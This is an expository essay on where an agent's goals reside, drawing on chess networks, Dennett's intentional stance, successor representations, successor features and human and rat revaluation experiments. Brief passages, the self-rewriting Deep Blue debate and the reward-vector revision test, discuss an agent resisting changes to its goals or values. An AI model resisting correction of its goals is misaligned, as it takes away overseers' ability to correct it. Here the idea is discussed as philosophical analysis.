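Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimate of how likely each possible move was to lead to a win. The network plays the move with the highest prediction, without searching ahead. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives its rating in fast games on the website Lichess as 2895. On this scale, known as Elo, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% against them. Many people called this grandmaster strength, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid the word "grandmaster" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) because the same network was rated only 2299 in a tournament against other programs.

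Later networks are stronger. In a tournament, Monroe and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2466 on the same scale when it chose moves by value, and 2374 when it played the first choice of its policy output. Ratings also depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) rates Ruoss and colleagues' three networks between 2403 and 2584, with the middle-sized one highest.

The first premise fails for such play because terminal scores play no part in the choice of move, and there is no search to deepen. The absence of search can be disputed, since *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) regards a network that scores each possible move as a search of depth one, but the first premise fails on that view too.

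In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network that plays directly from its policy has a rating of 1,658, and adding 100,000 searches per move raises it to 3,251. Ruoss and colleagues' network could also be used with search, by supplying the evaluations for a minimax engine. Its outputs would then be estimates, because a terminal score could override them, which nothing does when the network plays on its own. As with the bonus for corner knights, whether a number is an estimate depends on the rest of the program.

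Ruoss and colleagues' network also has a weakness in positions it is winning easily. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100%, so it rates a checkmate in three moves no higher than a checkmate in five. It doesn't remember its earlier moves, and may switch from one winning plan to another until the game ends in a draw. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. The network behaves like the Atari agent that stayed at the top of the ladder. One could say that it wants a high predicted chance of winning more than it wants to win, but a player who wanted to win and couldn't stick to a plan would behave the same way.

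Leela's networks have a related weakness. Miłosz and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sandmann and others, in which a network often computed the winning move in its middle layers and then replaced it in the final layer with a safer one. Miłosz and colleagues attribute this to imitation rather than a preference for safety, since the network learned to copy a search, and a move that suits a player who can search may not suit one who can't. They further trained a larger network of the same family, rewarding it for the results of games against itself. Its accuracy on checkmates in four moves rose from 77% to 81%, while its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. Training on puzzles alone improved its puzzle-solving most, but lowered its playing strength by about 260 Elo points. The researchers judged the network by game results, a standard that nothing in the network applies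 when it picks a move.

### Would Deep Blue keep its heuristics?

An online debate about whether humanity should preserve its values included a thought experiment about a version of Deep Blue that, unlike the real one, could rewrite itself. One participant argued that the 8,000 parts of its evaluation function are implementation details, because anyone who knew that the aim was to win at chess could build an equally good set from scratch. Insisting on the old parts, the participant argued, would cripple the machine's development. The participant thought that human values were similar.

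An opponent replied that this takes the programmers' point of view. If Deep Blue took joy in satisfying those 8,000 parts whether or not it won, it would care about the parts themselves, and losing them would be a disaster for it. Its programmers' aim would matter no more to it than evolution's "aim" matters to people.

Both are right about the machine they have in mind. The first has in mind an engine that judges a new evaluation function by whether it wins more games, as the Stockfish developers do when they test thousands of proposed changes a year. Such an engine would replace all 8,000 parts of its evaluation function if that won more games. The second has in mind an engine that judges changes by its present evaluations, as the disarmament campaigner did with the drug. Deep Blue's terminal scores overruled its evaluations whenever the two conflicted, so if we let it rewrite itself and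 changed nothing else, the first description would fit it better.

The first participant also replied that bad heuristics would be a problem even for an engine whose only goals were its 8,000 parts. Bad heuristics lose games, and the same heuristics would probably give very low scores to the positions just before the loss. An evaluation function is inconsistent if it gives a position 9 and then gives −30 to every position the opponent could force from it. An engine could detect this without knowing who won. Stockfish 18 does something similar on a small scale, adjusting its evaluations during a search according to patterns the search has found.

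An evaluation function can be consistent and still be useless, as it would be if it gave 0 to every position. An engine's evaluations also need to be tied to something outside them, which in chess is the terminal scores.

### The queen that came out early

The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no statement like "I should get my queen out early".

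Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, explains how this could happen. The least interesting possibility is that the program creates the goal while it runs, so the goal is in the system after all. For example, the program might have a rule to bring out its highest-rated piece under certain conditions, which happen to arise early in the game.

In another version, the program considers moves by its weaker pieces first, and considers queen moves only if none of those scores well enough. Its designers were thinking of the middle game and gave high scores to aggressive moves. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program gets to the queen too soon. Alternatively, the cause might be partly outside the program. The program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents might exploit this until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this case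 bringing out the queen is the opponent's goal.

Shannon's sum could also lead an engine with a shallow search to bring its queen out early, although the rule about legal moves doesn't mention queens. After each side has moved its king's pawn two squares, White's queen has 4 possible moves. At h5, on the edge of the board, it would have 13. Each legal move is worth 0.1, so moving the queen there gains 0.9 from its own moves, nearly as much as a pawn.

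None of the parts of these programs is a goal of bringing the queen out early, yet describing the programs as having that goal predicts their moves. So a goal that explains an engine's behaviour need not correspond to any one component. An engine can also contain a matching instruction without having the goal. Cummins imagines a program that contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". He denies that even this program thinks it should bring out its queen, because it executes the rule without representing it. The program follows a rule that its programmer believed, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without knowing a rule about stretching.

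This distinction makes it unclear whether terminal scores pass the ownership test. "If this is checkmate, return −1000" is also an instruction the engine executes. While it runs, the engine represents that a particular line ends in −1000 and compares this with the scores of other lines. It therefore represents how good particular endings are, but nowhere represents that it ought to win. Whether this is enough depends on how much we require of a goal. The early-queen programs represent less, since they never compare futures by when the queen came out.

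Dennett's approach lets us ascribe a goal to a chess computer without finding it among the parts. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting the computer's next move. From the physical stance, we trace the electric currents through the machine. From the design stance, we follow the program's instructions and assume the hardware works. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the computer as a rational agent, ascribe goals and information to it, and work out the most reasonable move. Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already so complicated that only the intentional stance was practical for an opponent. He said that doubts about whether they "really" have beliefs and desires are misplaced, because an intentional system is by definition something whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

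Dennett observes that when such a prediction fails, we usually revise our view of what the agent knows, or how it weighs its goals, before we doubt that it is rational. We can do the same with the engine that grabbed the queen. "It wants material" and "it wants to win but looks only two moves ahead" both predict the capture, but only the second predicts that the engine will leave the queen alone when someone doubles its search depth. The intentional stance therefore supports winning as that engine's goal, for the same reason that the losing-chess comparison did. For the engine without terminal scores, it supports collecting pieces, whatever its programmers intended.

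## The successor representation: value split into predictions and rewards

An agent that learns values by walking through a maze merges rewards and predictions into one number per room. The successor representation keeps them separate, much as a chess engine keeps its terminal scores separate from its estimates. The agent stores a table of how often it expects to visit each room and a list of the rewards in the rooms, and multiplies the two to calculate a value. The table looks like a belief and the list looks like a utility function, so the agent's goal seems to be in the list.

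### From the Bellman equation to the successor matrix

If an agent follows a fixed policy, the Bellman equation holds for all five rooms at once. Let V be the column of their values and R the column of their rewards. Let P be a table whose entry for rooms s and s′ is the probability that an agent in s moves to s′ next under the policy. The rows for Cheese and Water contain only zeros because the run ends there. Then

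V = R + γPV

Subtracting γPV from both sides gives (I − γP)V = R, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any column it multiplies unchanged. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of I − γP gives the form that Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization of Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use:

V = (I − γP)⁻¹R = MR

M is the successor matrix. Writing the inverse as a sum shows why it counts visits:

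M = I + γP + γ²P² + …

The first term counts the room the agent is in, the second counts the next room at a discount of 0.9, and the third counts the room after that at 0.81. No run in this maze visits more than three rooms, so all the later terms are zero. For an agent that always turns left, the matrix is:

| From | Start | Left | Right | Cheese | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
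| Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent calculates a room's value by multiplying each entry in the room's row by the matching reward and adding the results. Start is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, Left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and Right is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. These are the same values as before, but the 9 for Left is now the product of a prediction, 0.9, and a reward, 10.

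### Learning the matrix

*Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the successor representation to help agents apply what they learn about one state to others. Dayan proposed that an agent should treat two states as similar to the extent that similar states follow them. If the maze had a second passage to the cheese, the two passages would have nearly the same row, even if one had brick walls and the other wooden ones. Once an agent found out how good the cheese was, it could value both passages.

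Temporal-difference learning can fill in the table one row at a time. After a step from room s to room s′, the agent updates the whole row for s:

M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + η · [ 1ₛ + γ · M(s′,·) − M(s,·) ]

Here 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for room s and a 0 for every other room. This rule is the same as the one for learning values, with a visit in place of a reward. The Cheese column is therefore the value function of an imaginary agent that follows the same policy and gets a reward of 1 in the Cheese room and 0 everywhere else.

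With a step size of 0.5 and a table that starts at 0, these entries change as follows when the agent keeps turning left:

| After run | Left, from Left | Cheese, from Left | Cheese, from Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.45 | 0.875 |

The last two columns are exactly a tenth of the earlier agent's value estimates after the same runs, because cheese is worth 10. So this agent learns no faster, but what it learns doesn't depend on how much cheese is worth. It also needs more memory, since the table for a maze of 1,000 rooms has a million entries.

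### Two changes to the maze

Suppose the agent has learned the whole table and knows which turn leads to which passage. Then the cheese spoils, as in the earlier example, and the agent changes the reward for Cheese in its list from 10 to 1. Left is now worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Right is still worth 3.6, so the agent turns right on its next run. The agent with cached values still values Left at 9.

In *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) got the same result with neural networks whose only input was an image of a maze. After training, they raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 3 and updated only the reward weights, not the predictions. The estimated value of the best move from the opposite corner of the maze soon adjusted.

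Suppose instead that the cheese is fresh but a builder swaps the far ends of the passages, so that Left leads to the water and Right to the cheese. A planner that learns of the swap updates its world model, calculates 3.6 for Left and 9 for Right, and turns right. The successor table contains only totals over the rest of the run, with no separate entry for which room comes directly after the Left passage, so an agent using it can't take the swap into account and still scores Left at 9.

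| | Left | Right | Next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheese spoils:** correct values | 0.9 | 3.6 | right |
| Cached values | 9 | 3.6 | left |
| Successor representation | 0.9 | 3.6 | right |
| **Passages swap:** correct values | 3.6 | 9 | right |
| Cached values | 9 | 3.6 | left |
| Successor representation | 9 | 3.6 | left |

As the agent keeps walking the new route, its score for Left drops to 6.3, then 4.95, and approaches 3.6. Its score for Right stays at 3.6 because it hasn't gone there since the swap, so Left always scores slightly higher. The agent will never find the cheese unless it sometimes turns at random.

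Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both kinds of change in larger mazes and found the same pattern. When they put up a barrier and started the agent next to it, the agent corrected the row for that spot but not the rows for places further back, so on its next full run it would have headed for the barrier. They also tested an agent that stores P, the table of single steps, and recomputes M before each choice. That agent took the detour at once.

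### The case for the reward vector

The reward vector, R, does well on all four tests. It passes the belief test because swapping the passages gives the agent no reason to change R. It passes the control test because changing R with the table held fixed changes the agent's next turn. It passes the ownership test because the agent stores it. For the remaining test, an agent that could rewrite itself would replace an outdated table with an accurate one, but it would resist a change to R if it judged the change by its present rewards. No value function passes all four tests, and neither does a reward function that exists only in the environment.

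Researchers who use the design often describe it in these terms. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) consider tasks that share a layout and differ only in their rewards, and say that the tasks differ essentially in the agent's goal. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) interprets the weights on each part of the reward as preferences.

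### Predictions that depend on the old goal

The matrix depends on the agent's policy as well as its beliefs about the maze, because P combines the policy with the layout. In an example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, the expected discounted number of visits to one square on the shortest path is 0.16 for an agent that moves at random and 0.66 for an agent with the best policy, even though the walls are the same.

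An agent's policy usually depends on what it wanted when it learned the table. After the cheese spoils, the old row for Start still predicts a left turn, so it gives Start a value of 0.81 × 1 = 0.81, although the agent could get 3.24 by turning right. This error does no harm at Start, where the agent compares the two passages and turns right. But suppose the run begins in a hall with one door to Start and another to a pantry with a biscuit worth 2. The agent compares 0.81 with 2 and chooses the pantry. It underrates Start because it has a false belief about its own behavior and expects to turn left there.

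Russek and colleagues designed a test for this weakness. Their agent first learns to reach a reward from two starting points. Then they place a larger reward elsewhere and start the agent there so that it discovers the reward. From one of the old starting points, the agent still heads for the smaller reward, because its table predicts no visits to the new one. Recomputing M from P doesn't help, since P also depends on the old policy.

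The agent could instead store the table for the best policy, but it would have to use the rewards to work out that table, because the best policy depends on them. Russek and colleagues fix the weakness this way. Between choices, their third agent replays remembered steps and updates its predictions as if it would always take the best action under its current rewards. After 10,000 replayed steps, it heads for the larger reward. With too little replay, it can still respond to changes in reward, but not to those that require a new route or policy.

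A different repair works for some changes to the layout. In *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geerts, Stachenfeld and Burgess, 2019), the agent tracks how its predictions vary together. If predicted visits from Start and from the Left passage have always risen and fallen together, a discovery in the passage also changes the row for Start. This needs a lot of memory, since the 25 entries for a five-room maze require a second table with 625. The paper leaves changes of policy for later work.

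The reward vector could still be the agent's utility, because a prediction about one's own behaviour is a belief, and beliefs can be out of date. But the matrix and the reward vector are less independent than they look. Someone who saw only the matrix, with 0.9 for Left and 0 for Right in the row for Start, could guess that the agent used to prefer whatever was on the left. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, researchers have described this kind of behaviour as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit".

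### Rewards the agent has to learn

The agent also learns the list of rewards, so the list can be wrong. The agent turned right immediately after the cheese spoiled only because it corrected the entry for Cheese completely. If it moves the entry only halfway to the new reward on each visit, the first taste lowers it from 10 to 5.5. Left then scores 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, still more than the 3.6 for Right, so the agent goes left again. It turns right only after a second taste.

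Between the two tastes, the 5.5 is a mistaken estimate of the cheese's reward. If experience can show that an entry is mistaken, the entry is at least partly a belief about reward, although one could say that the agent still wants cheese, as Homer wanted the Milky Way until he bit into it.

Whether the list contains only rewards also depends on how the agent learns it. Barreto and colleagues fit the list by comparing predicted rewards with those the agent receives. Russek and colleagues instead use the temporal-difference error in the values. They point out that this gives correct values even when the table is unfinished. In that case, though, the list must contain something other than rewards.

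Suppose the table stops changing after the second run shown above, and the agent adjusts its list until its values for Left and Cheese are 9 and 10. Cheese has an entry of only 0.75 in its own row of the table, so its entry in the list must be 13.3 for the product to be 10. The Left row has 0.75 for Left and 0.225 for Cheese, so Left's value is 9 only if the list gives Left 8, although that passage is empty. If the cheese then spoils and the agent changes the list entry for Cheese to 1, the value of Left is still 0.75 × 8 + 0.225 × 1, or about 6.2, and the agent walks to the spoiled cheese. The list now contains part of the value function, much as the learned rewards did in Marklund and colleagues' theorem.

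### Features and weights

A table with a row and a column for every state is impractical for a robot with a camera. Barreto and colleagues therefore describe each state by a short list of features, φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φ · w

The agent learns to predict the discounted total of each feature. These totals, ψ, are its *successor features*, and the value is ψ · w. In the maze, the features could be food and drink, with weights of 10 and 4. The Left passage leads to 0.9 units of food and no drink, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The weights can change with the agent's condition, and Barreto and colleagues mention an animal that finds water more desirable when thirsty. If each state has its own feature, ψ is a row of the successor matrix and w is the list of rewards.

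The weights depend on an arbitrary choice of features, even though they now look like the agent's tastes. Suppose another programmer uses "nourishment", which is food plus drink, and "solidity", which is food minus drink. Cheese then has features of 1 and 1, and water has features of 1 and −1. With weights of 7 and 3, cheese is worth 7 + 3 = 10 and water is worth 7 − 3 = 4, as before. In general, replacing φ with Aφ and w with (Aᵀ)⁻¹w leaves every value unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

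The two agents also behave the same way once they have learned any new reward. If the reward for cheese drops to 1, the first agent's weights change from 10 and 4 to 1 and 4, and the second agent's change from 7 and 3 to 2.5 and −1.5. Someone reading the first program would say that the agent now likes food less, while someone reading the second might conclude that it cares less about nourishment and has started to dislike solid things. We can't tell from the agents' behaviour which description is right.

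Each room's reward is the same in both programs, so it is a better candidate for the utility than the individual weights are. But it combines what is in the room with how much the agent likes it, and the weights don't always separate these either. Barreto and colleagues note that a weight can represent how available something is as well as how desirable it is. A weight of 5 for food could mean that the agent has lost half its appetite or that the food is there only half the time.

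In an extreme case, the only feature is the reward itself, with a weight of 1. Barreto and colleagues mention this case to show that features can express any reward. The successor feature of the Left passage in this case is 9, the ordinary cached value, and the weight contains no information about what the agent wants. When the cheese spoils, this agent has to relearn its predictions, unlike the agents with two features.

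The weighted sum also restricts which rewards the agent can represent. If a robot should serve tea at 60 degrees and its only feature is the temperature, any weight other than zero makes hotter tea always better or always worse. In *Successor Feature Representations*, Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021) remove this restriction by predicting how often each combination of feature values will occur, instead of each feature's total. The agent can then apply any reward function to those combinations.

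Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that their learning rule finds the correct predictions, except for errors that don't affect the expected reward. An agent that values cheese at 10 and water at 4 could therefore predict 0.2 too much cheese and 0.5 too little water, because 0.2 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. They consider such errors harmless, which is true under the current reward. But if the value of cheese then dropped to 1, the same errors would make the agent's value estimate 1.8 too low. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent's beliefs are accurate only as far as they matter to its current goal.

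### How the choice of features limits what an agent can want

No setting of the weights can make an agent care about something its features leave out. An agent whose features are food and drink can't prefer a warm room to a cold one. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) says that features often represent "aspects of the environment that the agent cares about", so the choice of features settles part of what the agent cares about before it has any weights. The model in *Reward Bases* goes further by keeping predictions only for the kinds of reward relevant to the animal. In a room of 36 squares with three types of object, the model does as well as the successor representation when the rewards change, with much less computation.

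Aronowitz argues that dividing the world into states is part of valuing, but starts with a case where the states are only a sign of the values. A robot built to trim the hedges in a maze needs to represent their height, while one built to find the way out needs only a floor plan. The designer chooses the division that best balances the quality of the robot's plans against the computation required. An observer could guess each robot's job from its states, but only because the designer chose the states to suit the job. Aronowitz accepts that in such robots the reward alone is the value.

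In people, the division into states has other sources. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching a video tended to mark a new event when a moving figure changed direction, and German speakers did not. Old values can also persist in the division, as in Masha's habit of asking herself "meat or dairy?". Keeping every division in line with one's current values would also take a lot of thought. Our states therefore contain information about values that we couldn't recover from our present rewards, and that information has causes we can understand. Aronowitz concludes that our valuing consists partly in our states.

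The conclusion affects how we should describe people. In one of Aronowitz's examples, Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows that the coating matters more to birds. If values are rewards, Hamza cares fully about birds but plans badly. Aronowitz says instead that Hamza is ambivalent, and could become consistent by changing either his categories or his explicit values. Another character, Zaid, has never cared about birds, but picks up categories from his brother that reflect a concern for them. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring, but is not sure that readers will share the intuition.

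A lapse of attention would explain Hamza's choice of window at least as easily. If someone reminded him about coatings and he changed his order with relief, that would suggest that he had valued birds all along and that his categories were only a poor tool. If he kept forgetting, it would be fairer to call him ambivalent. The argument is more convincing as an account of what limits our wants than as evidence that the categories are wants themselves.

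It may apply to some artificial agents too. In one of Barreto and colleagues' experiments, the agent learned its features from the first 20 of 250 tasks and used them for the rest. Kulkarni and colleagues also trained their features partly to predict rewards. Like Masha's categories, the features of such agents come from earlier goals and aren't simply the best ones for the current goal.

### Reusing old policies

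Barreto and colleagues reduce the dependence on a single old policy by storing successor features for each policy the agent has learned. In their method, *generalised policy improvement*, when the reward changes, the agent uses the new weights to compute each action's value under every stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. They prove that, from every state, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored one. If the stored values can be wrong by up to ε, the resulting policy's value can fall below that of the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

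This solves the problem in the hall if the agent has also stored a policy of always turning right. Under that policy, the entry for Water in Start's row is 0.81, so Start is worth 3.24. The agent uses this instead of the lower value of 0.81, so it prefers Start to the biscuit and turns right when it gets there. The new policy can be better than every stored policy because it can follow different stored policies in different rooms.

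An agent that relies on stored successor tables can still miss a reward that none of the old policies leads to. Suppose the Right passage has a side door to a room with coffee, and neither stored policy goes through it. If coffee becomes worth 20, the agent at Start could get 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 by going there. But both tables predict no visits to the coffee from Start, so the agent ignores it. The method also fails if the passages are swapped, because every stored table is based on the old layout.

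A second theorem bounds the loss by the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has already found the best policy. With a discount of 0.9 and features no larger than 1, the loss is at most 20 times that distance, plus an allowance for errors. If cheese has a weight of 10 in the nearest stored weights and the new weight is 9.9, the agent loses at most 2. If the new weight is 1, the bound is 180, far more than any run in the maze could earn. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that are not weighted sums of the features.

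The method did much better in practice than the looser bounds suggest. Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect objects in four rooms, and changed the rewards for three classes of object every 20,000 steps. Over the 250 resulting tasks, the method earned on average more than twice as much reward as a rival that also reused old policies, and the rival earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

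In the Option Keyboard, a later extension that Carvalho and colleagues describe, the agent's goal is its task, and the weights are only a means of doing it. The agent chooses new weights in each state, so it can approach something at one moment and avoid it at the next. These weights pass the control test because they determine the agent's next action, but they fail the revision test because the agent replaces them whenever other weights would serve its task better.

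### Predictions for every goal

A newer family of methods aims to learn predictions for every goal in advance. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the setting. The agent first trains on records of which states followed which actions, with no rewards. Then someone gives it a reward function, and it has to produce a policy without further learning or planning.

The *forward-backward representation* does this with two neural networks. The backward network, B, turns each state into a short list of numbers. The forward network, F, takes a state, an action and a goal code, z, and also produces a short list. Training adjusts the networks until multiplying F by B gives the successor predictions for a policy suited to z. When a reward function r arrives, the agent computes its code by averaging r(s) · B(s) over many states, and then chooses the action with the highest value of

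Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z) · z

*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the same procedure.

In the five-room maze, B could have one number for each room. The code z would then be the list of rewards, apart from its scale, and F would supply a different successor table for each list. When the cheese spoils, the new z selects the table for an agent that turns right, and the value of Start immediately becomes 3.24. The agent in the hall then chooses correctly without replay or a store of old policies.

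This is a cleaner split, because changing the goal no longer makes the predictions wrong. F contains conditional beliefs of the form "an agent with this goal would go there", and those remain true whichever goal the agent has. Before anyone supplies a reward, the system has predictions for a range of goals but no goal to pursue. But *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) points out that z specifies both the policy and, at least approximately, the reward. Changing z therefore changes both what the agent wants and what it expects itself to do.

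The old problem with features also remains. According to *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method can in theory represent any reward function. In practice z has a limited length, and both *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) and *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantee the best policy only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. If B gave Cheese and Water the same numbers, a user who asked for cheese would get an agent that valued water just as much. Transforming B and F together, as with nourishment and solidity, can also produce the same behaviour from different codes. F still depends on the layout it was trained on, so swapping the passages would mislead this agent too.

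*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) drops the assumption that a goal is a sum of rewards. For example, one could ask its agent to visit the cheese and the water equally often. No list of rewards for the rooms can express this goal, for the same reason that none could express Alice's wish for two different buttons. The agent searches its stored behaviours for one whose predicted visits come closest to the request. In theory it can find any policy, but only with infinitely long codes, and in practice it finds a narrower set. No reward vector in the agent represents such a goal, because the utility depends on the whole pattern of visits.

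## What revaluation experiments show about animals and people

Psychologists can't inspect a brain the way an engineer can inspect a program, so they use revaluation experiments to infer whether it stores values, a successor table or a world model. They let an animal or a person learn a task, change the reward or the layout somewhere away from the starting point, and then return the subject to the start. If the subject immediately chooses differently, its brain must have combined what it learned about the change with something it learned earlier. As in the maze, a learner that relies on cached values can't do this after either kind of change, one that uses the successor representation can do it only after a reward change, and one that plans can do it after both.

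### Rats, levers and food that made them ill

In the classic experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Control rats were also made ill, but not after eating pellets. Back at the lever, the rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the control rats.

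The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not learn to stop pressing by receiving a pellet they now found revolting. They must therefore have known which food the lever used to deliver and that they no longer liked it, and a cached value for pressing contains neither fact.

According to Carvalho and colleagues, rats with moderate training press the lever less after the food loses its value, but rats with extensive training often keep pressing as before. Psychologists call this a habit. Damage to the prefrontal cortex also makes rats keep pressing, while disrupting the dopamine supply to the striatum has the opposite effect. One explanation is that the brain has both a planner and cached values, and relies on whichever is more certain. Cached values need many trials to settle, so they take over only after long training.

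A rat that keeps pressing may still have an outcome in mind, however. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, suggest that with long training the rat's idea of the outcome may broaden from a particular pellet to something like "tasty food". Illness after eating the pellets would then barely reduce the appeal of "tasty food". They compare this to walking past a building at mealtime and smelling something you can't identify, which can still make you hungry. On this account the rat still has a goal, but a vaguer one, and the usual test doesn't distinguish this from having no goal.

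Habits of this kind have been surprisingly hard to produce in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, failed in all five of their attempts, after an earlier study had apparently succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone app that produced habits with longer training. But the people who used the app most, and so had the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stop working for a reward once it had lost its value. This doesn't fit the idea that repetition alone creates habits.

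The problem may lie partly in the tests. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that when experimenters don't reduce the value of a reward enough, deliberate actions look like habits. Someone who still wants the crisps a little has a reason to keep pressing. Another test reverses the effect of the action, so that pressing prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also failed to detect habits with this test. The evidence that people come to act on cached values after long practice is therefore much weaker than the evidence for rats.

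### New rewards and new routes

Nearly all the older experiments changed only the reward, so a rat with a successor table would have passed them as easily as a rat that planned. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments designed to distinguish between these possibilities in people. Carvalho and colleagues review both experiments.

In one of them, 58 people each played 20 short games. In a typical game, they watched two sequences of pictures. Picture 1 led to picture 3 and then to picture 5, which paid $10. Picture 2 led to picture 4 and then to picture 6, which paid $1. After rating which starting picture they preferred, people saw only the later pictures, and something had changed:

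- In eight games the rewards swapped, so that picture 5 paid $1 and picture 6 paid $10.
- In eight games the routes swapped, so that picture 3 led to picture 6 and picture 4 led to picture 5.
- In four games nothing important changed.

People then rated pictures 1 and 2 again, without having seen either since the change. Both swaps make picture 2 the better start, so a planner should change their ratings equally in both cases. Someone with only cached values shouldn't change their ratings in either case, and someone with a successor table should change them only after the rewards are swapped. Mixing planning with cached values would shrink both changes by the same amount, so it couldn't produce a difference between them.

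People changed their ratings after both kinds of swap, but more when the rewards had swapped than when the routes had. No strategy on its own would produce this pattern. A person who gave equal weight to planning and a successor table would produce it, making the full change after a reward swap and half the change after a route swap. People also took longest to answer after a route swap, as expected if they had to do some planning. Their preferences barely moved in the games without a swap, so forgetting can't explain the result.

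A simpler explanation, though, is that people are pure planners who learn new rewards faster than new routes. The other experiment tested this with 88 people, who moved a character through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large reward appeared in a room that people had had little reason to enter. A planner who learns rewards quickly should have had no trouble, because only a reward had changed. But a successor table learned under the old choices predicts few visits to that room. Russek and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in their simulations.

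The odds that people switched to the better first move after an ordinary change of reward were about 2.2 times the odds after a change of route, and about 1.9 times the odds after the reward appeared in the neglected room. This was good evidence that people's predictions depend partly on their past choices.

A larger experiment has since failed to find that part of the pattern. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a virtual bar or a virtual apartment. People again adapted much better to new rewards than to new routes. The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment switched no more after a change of route than after no relevant change. But when a reward appeared in a neglected place, people adapted as well as they did to any other new reward.

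Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that people plan but learn routes slowly, which the castle experiment seemed to have ruled out. The second is that people use a successor table computed as if choices were random, which gives every path equal weight whatever the person prefers. The experiment could have produced such a table, because it began by making everyone take each of the four paths once. Musial and colleagues favour the second explanation because it fitted the choices slightly better, and because the low-risk drinkers in the apartment answered faster after a change of route (in about 529 milliseconds) than after an ordinary change of reward (576), when working through the new route should have made them slower. However, they added this explanation after seeing the data, and they accept that the results don't settle the matter.

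The choice between these explanations has limited bearing on where the goal is located, because a slow planner and a successor table both keep rewards separate from predictions. The random-choice table would separate them more cleanly than the tables in the maze, because its predictions would not reflect what the person used to want.

### Choosing how carefully to predict

People don't seem to use the same method all the time. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, had 100 people look for treasure on merchant boats, two at each of two islands. Each boat had its own hidden chance of carrying treasure. On half the trials, people chose an island and then a boat. On the others, a randomly chosen boat came to them and they saw whether it had treasure, so they learned about a boat without choosing its island.

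Suppose the two boats at an island have chances of reward of 0.85 and 0.15, and you have been choosing the better one nine times out of ten. A planner values the island by its best boat, at 0.85. A successor table weights the boats by how often you choose them, which gives 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.78. If the boats then swap chances, the planner still values the island at 0.85 once it has learned of the swap, but the successor table still weights the boats by your old choices, which gives 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.22.

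The way each visiting boat affected people's next choice of island showed that they mixed planning with the successor representation. Kahn and Daw also changed the chances of reward every so often. The successor representation had a weight of about 0.60 when the better boat at each island stayed the same, and 0.34 when the better boat changed. The model estimated that the weight was lower in the second case for 93 of the 100 people. People apparently planned more when their old predictions had become unreliable.

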